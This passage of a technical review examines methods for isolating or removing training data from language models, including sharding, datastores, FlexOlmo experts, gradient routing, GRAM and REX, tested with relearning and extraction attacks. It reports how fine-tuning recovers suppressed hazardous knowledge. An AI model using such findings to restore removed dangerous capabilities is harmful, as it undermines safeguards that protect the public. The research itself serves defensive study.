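With suppression, relearning took about 20 times as much text as with filtering alone, and the neighbouring subject suffered only modest damage. This ratio grew with model size, from three in the smallest model. The amounts are still tiny. At 20,000 tokens per manual, the 2.09 million tokens needed with suppression equal about 105 pump manuals, and the filtered model needed only five manuals' worth.

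Glarou and Jaggi measured something different from O'Brien and colleagues, which may explain the gap between five manuals' worth of text and the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. A model's loss on medical papers can fall quickly as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact. A quick recovery by Glarou and Jaggi's measure doesn't show that the filtered model had already learned medicine despite the filtering. A relearning test needs a reference model for comparison, because even a model that never saw the data will learn it at some speed.

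A model can also fail that standard by relearning too slowly. The reference model here uses filtering alone and needs 0.10 million tokens. A model that needs 2.09 million is easy to distinguish from it, so it fails counterfactual independence at any small ε. It also fails provenance, because every step of gradient ascent updated its parameters on excluded documents. Something in those parameters now interferes with learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models contain less medical knowledge than the filtered ones or the same knowledge arranged differently.

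If suppression also works in larger models and on dangerous subjects, which nobody has yet shown, an evaluator might well prefer a model that resists learning virology to one that was never trained on it. A rights holder, however, would object that the developer had trained on documents it said it left out.

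## Keeping data in separately trained parts

A developer that wants to be able to remove some data later can train a separate part of the system on it. If the data has influenced no other part, deleting that part removes all of its influence, and nobody needs a forget set or a relearning test. It is hard to make the parts work together without letting them learn from one another's data.

### Shards

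Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) for organisations that must delete people's records on request. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, starting from random parameters and sharing no gradients. The 20 models classify a picture by voting. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The new set of models has the same probability distribution as if the record had never been there, which is counterfactual independence with ε = 0.

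The developer also adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the withdrawn record was added, which cuts the work by up to a third on average.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the share of the data in affected shards is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

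With 20 shards, this comes to 34% for 8 requests, 60% for 18 and 86% for 39. The main experiments used these numbers of requests, which explain most of the results. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting over for a set of shopping records, 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers and only 1.36 times faster for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Sharding lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the first two datasets. On ImageNet, the share of photographs whose correct label was among the models' five best guesses fell by about 19 points, because each model trained on only a twentieth of the photographs, too few to learn a thousand categories well. Language is probably no easier to learn from a fraction of the data. If the pump firm trained one model on its manuals and another on web text, deleting the second would leave only the tiny reference model.

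Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy by starting every shard's model from a base model trained on public data. In a test with ten shards, the gap in top-five accuracy fell below one percentage point. But the base model's data was not in any shard, so retraining a shard's model could not remove any of it.

They also say that the method of combining the models should not learn from the training data. They considered a controller that learns which model to rely on for each input, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and the developer would have to retrain it whenever someone withdrew a record it had learned from.

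Data can also influence a model before training starts. Developers usually remove near-duplicates first, and *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) shows how this complicates deletion. Under the rule it studies, a document is left out if it resembles any earlier one, even one that was itself left out. Suppose b resembles a, and c resembles b but not a, so that only a is included. If b's owner withdraws it, nothing blocks c any more, and a model retrained on the remaining documents would learn from c. Deleting b therefore changes what the reference model should be, even though the original model was never trained on b. In a test on 1,001 questions from a Linux help site, this happened at 13 of 51 similarity thresholds.

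The pump firm could run into this problem if it removed duplicates across all its sources. It might process the forum scan first and then discard the licensed manual as a duplicate. Deleting the part trained on web text would then delete the torque figure too, although the firm has a licence for it. Removing duplicates separately within each source avoids this.

### A datastore for the risky text

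Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, kept risky text out of the model's parameters. In their main experiments, they trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and permissively licensed material, mostly program code. They put copyrighted books, news and private emails in a datastore that the model retrieves from only when it produces text.

The better of their two methods works token by token. For every token in the datastore, the program stores a list of numbers representing the text that came before it. When the model is about to predict a token, the program finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most like the current text, and turns their tokens into a second set of probabilities. The final probability is a weighted average:

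p(y|x) = λ p_model(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_store(y|x)

Suppose λ is 0.5, the model alone gives "45" a probability of 0.02, and the datastore, which contains the forum scan, gives it 0.90. The average is 0.46. If the operator deletes the scan and no other entry supports the figure, the average drops to 0.01. The operator can delete documents one at a time without retraining.

Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text, most of them poorly covered by the training data, the model's perplexity was 19.0 without a datastore and 12.0 with one. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text without such licences, had a perplexity of 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90% of the gap. The test was favourable because each datastore held up to a billion tokens of the same kind of text the model was tested on.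 Pythia also improves with a datastore.

With six Harry Potter novels in the datastore, the average perplexity on the seventh was 12.9. As expected, removing them raised it to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model without a datastore.

SILO is considerably slower than an ordinary model, and Min and colleagues don't claim that it removes legal risk. It can still copy passages from the datastore, and its operator may need permission to keep them there. But SILO supports an isolation claim better than the pump firm's retrieval system does, because its operator can switch off the risky text and keep a model trained on permissive text. The firm can only switch off its approved manuals, which are in the datastore, because the web text is in the model's parameters.

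### FlexOlmo

A datastore supplies text to a model but doesn't train it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which each expert corresponds to one dataset. The design is meant to let owners of closed data, such as hospitals and publishers, train part of a shared model without handing over their data, and withdraw later.

Training starts from a public model of seven billion parameters, itself trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the public model's feedforward blocks, the large blocks of parameters that become experts, and places the copy beside the original. The owner then trains only the copy, and a routing entry for it, on its own data. The original blocks stay frozen, as do the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen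 blocks, experts that were never trained together can be combined. In a test that combined four experts without tuning the router afterward, the model scored 46.7 on average when the experts were trained this way and 38.8 when they were not.

At each layer, a token arrives as a list of numbers x. The router holds a list of the same length for each expert, written r_pub for the public expert and r₁ to r_n for the others. An expert's score is the dot product of its list with x, and the layer adds up the results of the k experts with the highest scores:

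sᵢ = rᵢ · x

y = Σ softmax(s)ᵢ Mᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the softmax turns each score sᵢ into a weight by dividing e^sᵢ by the sum of these powers over the experts. Each rᵢ starts as an average of numerical summaries of documents from the owner's dataset, Dᵢ, and the owner then adjusts it by training on Dᵢ. Each contributed expert also gets a negative constant, bᵢ, that makes it a little harder to select, because in training it competed only with the public expert.

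Only Mᵢ, rᵢ and bᵢ depend on dataset Dᵢ. Everything else is frozen or trained by someone who never had Dᵢ. Suppose a small model has three experts, all active, with scores of 3 for news, 2 for code and 1 for the public expert, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the news publisher withdraws and the developer deletes the news expert, the weights for code and the public expert become 0.73 and 0.27, as they would be if the publisher had never joined. The remaining model is counterfactually independent of Dᵢ with ε = 0. It may still contain a fact from Dᵢ, but only if the fact was also in someone else's data.

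If the developer published the public model beforehand, anyone can check that its frozen parameters are unchanged in the combined model. But this check can't rule out that the owner of the code expert also trained it on the news.

### What the separation costs

Shi and colleagues tested the full design with the public model and seven further datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stood in for closed data, since the researchers had access to all of them. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token. The researchers report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks. The average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%, so the 41% must come from a different way of averaging. Relative gains can be very large on tasks where the public model scored near zero. In coding, for example,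 the public model scored 1.1 and the combined model scored 17.2.

FlexOlmo performed worse than a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the same data, but the joint model used twice the computation. With four datasets, the public model scored 36.9, FlexOlmo with its router tuned scored 47.8, and the joint model scored 51.5. FlexOlmo therefore achieved about three-quarters of the joint model's gain over the public model. When the joint model was limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore to half the data, it scored 46.3.

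The researchers also tested whether someone who has the combined model could extract an owner's data. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The attack extracted 0.7% of documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from the mathematics expert's model on its own. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not seen the dataset, apparently because some openings allow only one natural continuation. The rate was 60% for a model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, which shows that the attack works when a model has memorized much of its data.

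On these figures, about 60 of the 10,000 documents were extracted because of the mathematics expert. That may be tolerable for a publisher but not for a hospital, and Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy. Withdrawing an expert doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

### How the guarantee breaks

The scores of 47.8 and 52.4 include the optional step of tuning the router. Each owner trains a small classifier to find public documents that resemble its own data, and the developer then tunes the whole router on those documents and other public text. The tuning uses no contributed documents, but the classifiers learned from the contributed data, and the experts were active while the router's entries adjusted to one another. If the developer later deletes the news expert, the entries for the other experts still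 carry a slight influence from the news. Bourtoule and colleagues avoided this problem by not using a trained controller. The guarantee strictly holds only if the developer skips the tuning, which gives a score of 51.3, or repeats it after every withdrawal.

Further training of the combined model would weaken the separation between its parts even more. Suppose a developer turns FlexOlmo into a chat assistant by fine-tuning all its parts together on harmless conversations. Every gradient depends on the news expert's contribution to the output, so the other parts adjust to an expert shaped by the news data. Deleting that expert afterwards leaves those adjustments in place. Fine-tuning on contributed data would be worse, because that data would then influence the shared parts directly.

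Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to keep this later training modular too. Their method, BAR, trains separate experts for mathematics, code, use of software tools, and safety. Keeping the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does, didn't work. The tool expert had to learn new symbols, and its tool-use score rose from 20.3 to 46.4 when the researchers also trained the layers that read and write tokens. BAR therefore lets some experts change shared layers, then averages the different versions. It trains the router on a 5% sample of fine-tuning data from every domain.

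Deleting an expert from the finished BAR model no longer removes all of its data's influence. If the shared layers average four versions, a quarter of the change made by each remains. The developer could still remove that influence exactly by going back to the separate versions, averaging the other three and retraining the router on their data, but someone who has only the finished model can't.

BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything and 47.8 for one that repeated only the last stages of training. Modular training therefore reduced quality only slightly here, but the model gets bigger with every expert.

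In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank FlexOlmo by replacing six of its experts with low-rank adapters on the public expert, without any new training. This cut the model from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters, and the average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the size of each adapter by its results on the same benchmarks, so the gain in quality may be overstated, though the saving in size is not in doubt.

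Sewon Min, who worked on SILO, FlexOlmo and BAR, also helped develop a design that gives up separate training. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) argues that assigning data to fixed domains limits a model's performance. It trains all experts jointly but restricts all tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, so groups of experts come to specialise in subjects. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowers scores on single-subject tests by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

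The pump firm could keep the quarter of EMO's experts that its manuals activate most and discard the rest. The resulting model would be smaller but no better isolated, because EMO, like an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, doesn't assign experts by source.

### Which part can be removed

In all these designs except EMO, what a developer can remove depends on the order of training. Write F for a foundation trained on data D_F, and M for a module trained on data D_M on top of it:

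F = train(D_F)

M = train(D_M, starting from F)

Deleting M removes the influence of D_M, because D_M never affected F. Deleting F doesn't remove the influence of D_F, which also affected M through F, and it leaves M unable to run. *FlexMoRE* has this dependence because each of its adapters is a correction to the public expert and calls that expert whenever it runs. For Morrison and colleagues, the dependence means that upgrading the model under their experts requires retraining all of them.

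The invented firm's web text is in the foundation and its manuals are in the module, which is the reverse of what its claim requires. If it trained a separate adapter for each manufacturer, it could make each of these suppliers a useful promise to remove their manuals completely from the product on request. But it told customers that the web text is absent, and deleting an adapter can't remove that text's influence from the foundation. Replacing the adapter with a full-sized FlexOlmo expert wouldn't help, because FlexOlmo's public model also learned from web text, which FlexOlmo's guarantee doesn't cover.

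The firm would need a base model trained on approved data, with any other data confined to modules added on top. It could start from Comma, the openly licensed model, fine-tune it on the manuals, and offer a web-trained expert as an option. Customers who need the isolation claim would leave the expert out and accept a weaker product.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could ask for the same arrangement, with virology in a module that the developer gives only to vetted scientists. Deleting the module would remove what it learned, but the public version would keep any virology the foundation had learned, so the developer has to filter the foundation's data as well. Even a filtered foundation can perform well in the excluded subject. Shi and colleagues filtered news articles out of the training text for FlexOlmo's public model, and it still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7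 for the full model with its news expert.

Sorting a dangerous paper into the foundation by mistake is more serious than sorting a harmless biology paper into the virology module, which makes the public version slightly worse at biology. The dangerous paper can influence every part of the system, and to remove its influence exactly, the developer must retrain the foundation and every module built on it.

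## Confining data to removable parts of one network

Researchers developed gradient routing partly to reduce the harm from mistakes in sorting the data. All the data trains a single network, but text that the developer has labelled for possible removal mainly updates certain parameters, which the developer can delete later. Unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update those parameters too. The tradeoff is that the data is not separated exactly. In the main experiments on language models so far, some excluded data also updated parameters that stay in the model, so the design does not guarantee isolation, and the evidence for it comes from measurements.

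### Masking the gradient

An ordinary training step adjusts every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the step becomes

θ_new = θ_old − η m(d) ⊙ ∇L(θ_old)

where d is a piece of text, m(d) is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per parameter, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The whole network still predicts the text, but only the parameters with a one learn from it. After training, the developer sets the designated parameters to zero, which is called ablation.

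Cloud and colleagues applied their masks slightly earlier in the calculation. Training computes gradients backwards, from the output to the first layer, and they blocked the gradients at the outputs of chosen layers. This also changes the gradients of the layers before those, and some parameters outside the designated part still learn from the text.

In their largest test, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Ablating those units damaged the model badly, raising its loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology papers. The researchers repaired it with 32 steps of training on web text, then trained it for 20 steps on two virology papers. Its loss on other virology papers was still 0.182 higher than before ablation, compared with 0.032 on web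 text. The effect is modest, as the model gave the right token about 17% less probability on average. But the increase on virology papers was almost as large, at 0.171, when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so routing those tokens had also moved some related knowledge into the ablated units.

### The rules of SGTM

*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM masks the parameters' own gradients in every layer, as in the formula above, and uses a different rule for each of three kinds of text.

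| Text | Part of the network that predicts it | Designated parameters | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as excluded | All of it | Updated | Not updated |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All of it | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled as approved | All except the designated parameters | Not updated | Updated |

The last rule teaches the rest of the network to manage without the designated part, so that deleting it later does little damage.

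The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they designated 64 of 2,048 feedforward units and one of 32 attention heads for Spanish. They then left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as an imperfect classifier would. Once even a small share was unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but left the model slightly worse at English.

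SGTM would not meet the strict readings of the isolation claim here even with perfect labels. Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't, so both languages updated the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The embeddings stay in the model after ablation. Most of the English text was unlabelled and passed through the Spanish part during training, so the gradients for the other parameters depended on what the Spanish part had learned. The same problem arises when a developer fine-tunes all of FlexOlmo's experts together.

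### Measuring leakage

To find out how much Spanish reached the rest of the network, the researchers trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish text. They could then look up the loss of an ablated SGTM model on the curve and read off how much ordinary training would have produced the same result. They define leakage as

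leakage = equivalent tokens of ordinary training / unlabelled excluded tokens

One SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to eight million parameters.

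The 0.007 figure may be too low. An ablated model can score badly on Spanish simply because it gives every Spanish token a tiny probability, which a small adjustment could correct. The researchers made this adjustment in their other tests but left it out when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple.

A small leakage rate can also amount to a lot of text when the dataset is large. Suppose that 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set is hazardous and the labels miss a fifth of that, or three billion tokens. At the same leakage rate, the model would learn as much from them as from ordinary training on 20 million tokens, about 1,000 pump manuals' worth. The amount would be much smaller if leakage keeps falling as models grow, but nobody has measured leakage in a large model.

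### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use the term *absorption* for the tendency of unlabelled text to update the designated part. In their explanation, labelled text first creates useful features in the designated part, and those features then help the network predict similar unlabelled text. Because the network already predicts that text well, other parameters are under less pressure to learn the same thing.

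As with gradient ascent, the update to a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose the network trains on an unlabelled Spanish story. If the designated part has learned no Spanish, p might be 0.02 and the factor 0.98. If it has learned enough to raise p to 0.90, the factor is 0.10, so the rest of the network receives an update about a tenth as large.

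Confining unlabelled excluded data to the designated part only works if that part helps to predict unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, in which each text uses either a module for excluded data or a module for everything else. Unlabelled excluded stories went to the module for everything else, which learned from them normally. Removing the excluded-data module was therefore useless unless every excluded story had a label.

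Another experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* partly supports this explanation. The researchers measured how strongly new stories would update each group of parameters in a trained SGTM model without masking. Spanish stories would update the Spanish parameters much more strongly than English stories would. But both languages would update the other parameters by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with a leakage below 2%. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The leakage measurements are therefore stronger evidence that absorption happens than they are for any explanation of how it happens.

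### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Labels for whole documents also miss passages on other topics inside them. To test SGTM under these conditions, the same researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

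SGTM ended with a higher loss on biology than either filter. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strict filter and worse than the weak one. It needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same performance on general topics.

In a relearning test, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. SGTM's advantage over weak filtering is small and may come partly from the SGTM model's slightly worse general performance. When the researchers started from a weakly filtered model that was equally poor on general topics, the two relearning curves eventually met.

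### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one model that could replace several filtered ones. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feedforward block. The block's output is

y = E_core(x) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where E_core is the ordinary block, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. With four modules, this gives 16 possible combinations, so the operator could give a vetted laboratory the virology module and leave it out for everyone else.

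The label on each text determines which parameters training updates. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict the text together. Training always updates the module, and it updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too, so that the core works about equally well with modules on or off.

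#### The compute ratio

A given drop in loss takes more training at some points than at others, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into amounts of training. They fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model as it trains on all the data. If s(ℓ) is the step at which that curve reaches the loss ℓ, the compute ratio of another model is

CR = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

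If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and first reached the tested model's loss on virology at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.60. A model never trained on virology still scores well above zero, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English.

In a small test on children's stories with four removable topics, models trained on filtered data had an average ratio of 0.78 on topics they had not seen. GRAM scored 0.77 with the modules for those topics removed. After fine-tuning on a few stories about the missing topics, the filtered models rose to 0.87 and GRAM to 0.86. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes the output on the data to be forgotten as random as possible, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery.

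#### Larger models and missing labels

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to matching the results of filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five.

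The researchers then varied the model's size from 50 million to five billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM followed filtering closely at every size. On the removed subjects, both methods fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased, and fine-tuning recovered less. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The fine-tuning attack also used about 0.5 million tokens per subject at every size, so it became weaker relative to the original training as the models grew. An attacker with more text would probably recover more.

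GRAM did much better than filtering at removing subjects when labels were missing. In a test on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, and its average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained on that half with all modules switched on, and its ratio after ablation was 0.60. GRAM's performance on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

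However, the missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing a hazardous method whenever it appears in a veterinary paper. If no labelled text resembles that paper, the virology module may have learned nothing that helps it absorb the paper's content. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

#### Why GRAM does not meet the provenance reading

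Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general parameters as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology. In the realistic experiment, GRAM froze them only about half of the time, because it updated them on a sensitive text with probability 0.5. The researchers also sampled virology at three times its share of the data, so training on about 60 million virology tokens, counting repeats, updated parameters that remain after the module is removed. GRAM therefore approximates the performance of a model trained on filtered data, but it does not meet the isolation claim when that is read as a claim about provenance.

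A developer could choose stricter settings, so that sensitive text never updated the shared parameters and general text never passed through a module. If the labels were correct, the shared parameters would then learn exactly what they would have learned without the sensitive text, and deleting a module would completely remove the influence of its text, as it does in FlexOlmo. But the looser settings exist because they improve the model. On the children's stories, never updating the shared parameters on removable topics gave a ratio of 0.88 on the topics whose modules stayed on, compared with 1.04 when the shared parameters always learned from them. The stricter setting also improved removal, lowering the ratio on removed topics from 0.89 to 0.69.

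A simpler method gives an exact result. Roland and colleagues also trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adapter on each subject. Deleting an adapter leaves a base model that was never trained on labelled sensitive text. With complete labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM for the same amount of training, although the small quantity of sensitive text favoured them. They did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing, and performance dropped when several ran at once. A developer with trustworthy labels could make a stronger isolation claim with adapters, but GRAM is more useful if the developer suspects that much of the sensitive text is unlabelled.

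### A removable part for every source

SGTM and GRAM need a list of subjects before training starts. Rights holders are more likely to ask a developer to remove a particular book or website than a whole subject, and nobody knows in advance which one. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a design called NULLs that treats every source as potentially removable.

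Each feedforward layer has a shared backbone of 500 units, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. A random-number generator seeded with a source's name picks the same 100 sinks for that source every time. Text from the source then trains the backbone and those 100 sinks. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source.

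NULLs doesn't mask any article's updates to the backbone, so it fails the provenance reading completely. The separation comes from competition between texts. Each sink is active for one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, while all six million articles update the backbone. A fact found in only one article survives better in that article's sinks, where fewer other updates disturb it. Once the sinks supply the fact, the backbone gets little training signal to learn it. When many articles repeat a fact, their updates reinforce it in the backbone.

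Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with the average probability of plausible wrong ones. To forget an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model then mostly lost the facts that only that article contained but kept facts that appeared elsewhere or that a reader could infer. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts from related articles about as much as the facts they were supposed to remove.

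If the developer of the pump firm's base model had used NULLs, the firm could switch off the forum scan's sinks and still expect the model to give the torque it learned from the licensed manual. But the web's general influence would remain in the backbone, so the firm couldn't claim that its product draws only on licensed data.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a similar model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for all the books. With those sinks switched off, the model relearned the books at about the same speed as a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning an ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO reversed the unlearning within ten steps. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better on NULLs than on the model that had never seen the books.

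Switching sinks off does not delete them. If a developer publishes the whole model, anyone who knows the source's name and the generator can switch its sinks back on. The developer can set them to zero instead, but other articles use them too. Each permanent deletion removes 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, and with random choices, half of them would be gone after about 55 articles:

(1 − 100/8,000)^55 ≈ 0.50

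Permanent deletion on this scale is therefore practical only for a few requests, unless the pool is much larger. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for a request that spans several sources, such as one to remove every quotation from one novelist.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All the methods above require a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from existing pretrained mixture-of-experts models. Its method, REX, tries to move hazardous knowledge into new experts and then remove those experts.

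In each layer, the program first finds the eight experts used most often for hazardous text relative to general text. It copies them to make eight new experts and weakens the originals by scaling down their parameters. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while both update the router. Two extra loss terms encourage the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Because the old experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, they should get worse at predicting it.

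Removing the new experts removes only part of the hazardous knowledge. Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology questions before treatment and 62.9% after the new experts were removed. Guessing gives 25%. The attention layers, the embeddings and the shared experts, which process every token, all learned from hazardous text in pretraining, and REX freezes them while it moves knowledge into the new experts. Some knowledge also stays in the old experts. Jin and colleagues therefore apply RMU after removing the new experts, which lowers the score to 32.4%.

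They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material.

| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | Biology score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts and then stripped of them | 32.4% | 42.8% |

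The score of 42.8% is far better than the result for RMU alone, but it requires the developer to reattach the new experts, fine-tune the complete model, and remove them again before publishing it. While attached, the new experts already handle hazardous text and receive most of the updates related to it. Fine-tuning the model without them brought the score back to 63.0%, almost exactly what it had been before RMU. The instructions contained no life science, so the knowledge must already have been in the remaining parameters.

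People who download the published model don't have the missing experts, so 63.0% is the better guide to what they could recover by ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on virology papers might recover more. The scores equivalent to the 42.8% figure were 41.3% for Gemma 4 and 55.0% for Intern-S2.

The new experts hold a real share of the knowledge. In Intern-S2, removing them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at about 79%. Reattaching them to the treated Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. REX could therefore help a developer who wants a full version for trusted users and a weaker one for the public. It doesn't produce a model free of the excluded data, because that data shaped nearly all of the parameters before REX began.

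### Entangled knowledge and untested conditions

Roland and colleagues say that where hazardous knowledge overlaps substantially with knowledge that legitimate users need, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method. Results from REX give an idea of how much useful knowledge can be lost. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on ordinary biology and health questions after treatment with REX, compared with 85.8% when the researchers applied only RMU. On other subjects, the two versions scored within about a point of each other. A doctor would notice the difference, and an evaluator might consider it a sign that REX had removed knowledge rather than only suppressing it.

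Most of the evidence for training with masks comes from measuring loss in small models, not from testing what someone could do with a model. The Wikipedia model was too small for a benchmark such as WMDP to give a meaningful result. Its higher loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than caused by a few extreme failures, but average loss over thousands of papers can't show whether a model lacks a critical step in a dangerous procedure.

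The effect of later training is also mostly unknown. Roland and colleagues don't know whether training on instructions and human preferences would strengthen or weaken the separation in GRAM. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses removable adapters during such training, but to remove cheating on tasks rather than to remove knowledge. Fine-tuning all parts of a GRAM model together could weaken the separation, as it does in FlexOlmo. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

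## Testing a finished model for traces of excluded data

A customer who doubts the pump firm's claim can usually examine only the finished model. Suppose she gets it to reproduce a page of a novel word for word. None of the 50,000 manuals contains that page, so the model learned it from excluded data and the isolation claim is false. If she tries 300 passages from novels and gets none of them, she knows only that those attempts failed. The model may have learned from the novels without memorising them, or it may have memorised passages that her prompts didn't bring out.

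Even a positive result is conclusive only if neither chance nor the approved data can explain it. The customer still has an easier task than a novelist who wants to prove that a developer used her book. The novelist has to rule out that the model learned a passage from a fan site that quotes it, whereas the customer only has to show that the passage came from outside the approved manuals.

### Membership inference

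*Membership inference* uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the first behaves differently on its training data than on other data. Their method could work against classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including when the data were hospital records.

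The simplest test for a language model uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the tester computes the model's loss on a passage and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is below some threshold. But some text is easy to predict anyway, so a standard safety warning will have a low loss even in a model that never saw the manual it came from. Better tests correct for this, for example by comparing the loss with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the passage.

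Researchers grade these tests by the probability that a passage from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. In *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six tests got between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia, a family of open models, and none significantly beat guessing. The study used versions of the models saved partway through training and compared text they had already been trained on with text that came later in the training data. The developers had shuffled the data, so there was no other systematic difference between the two sets of text.

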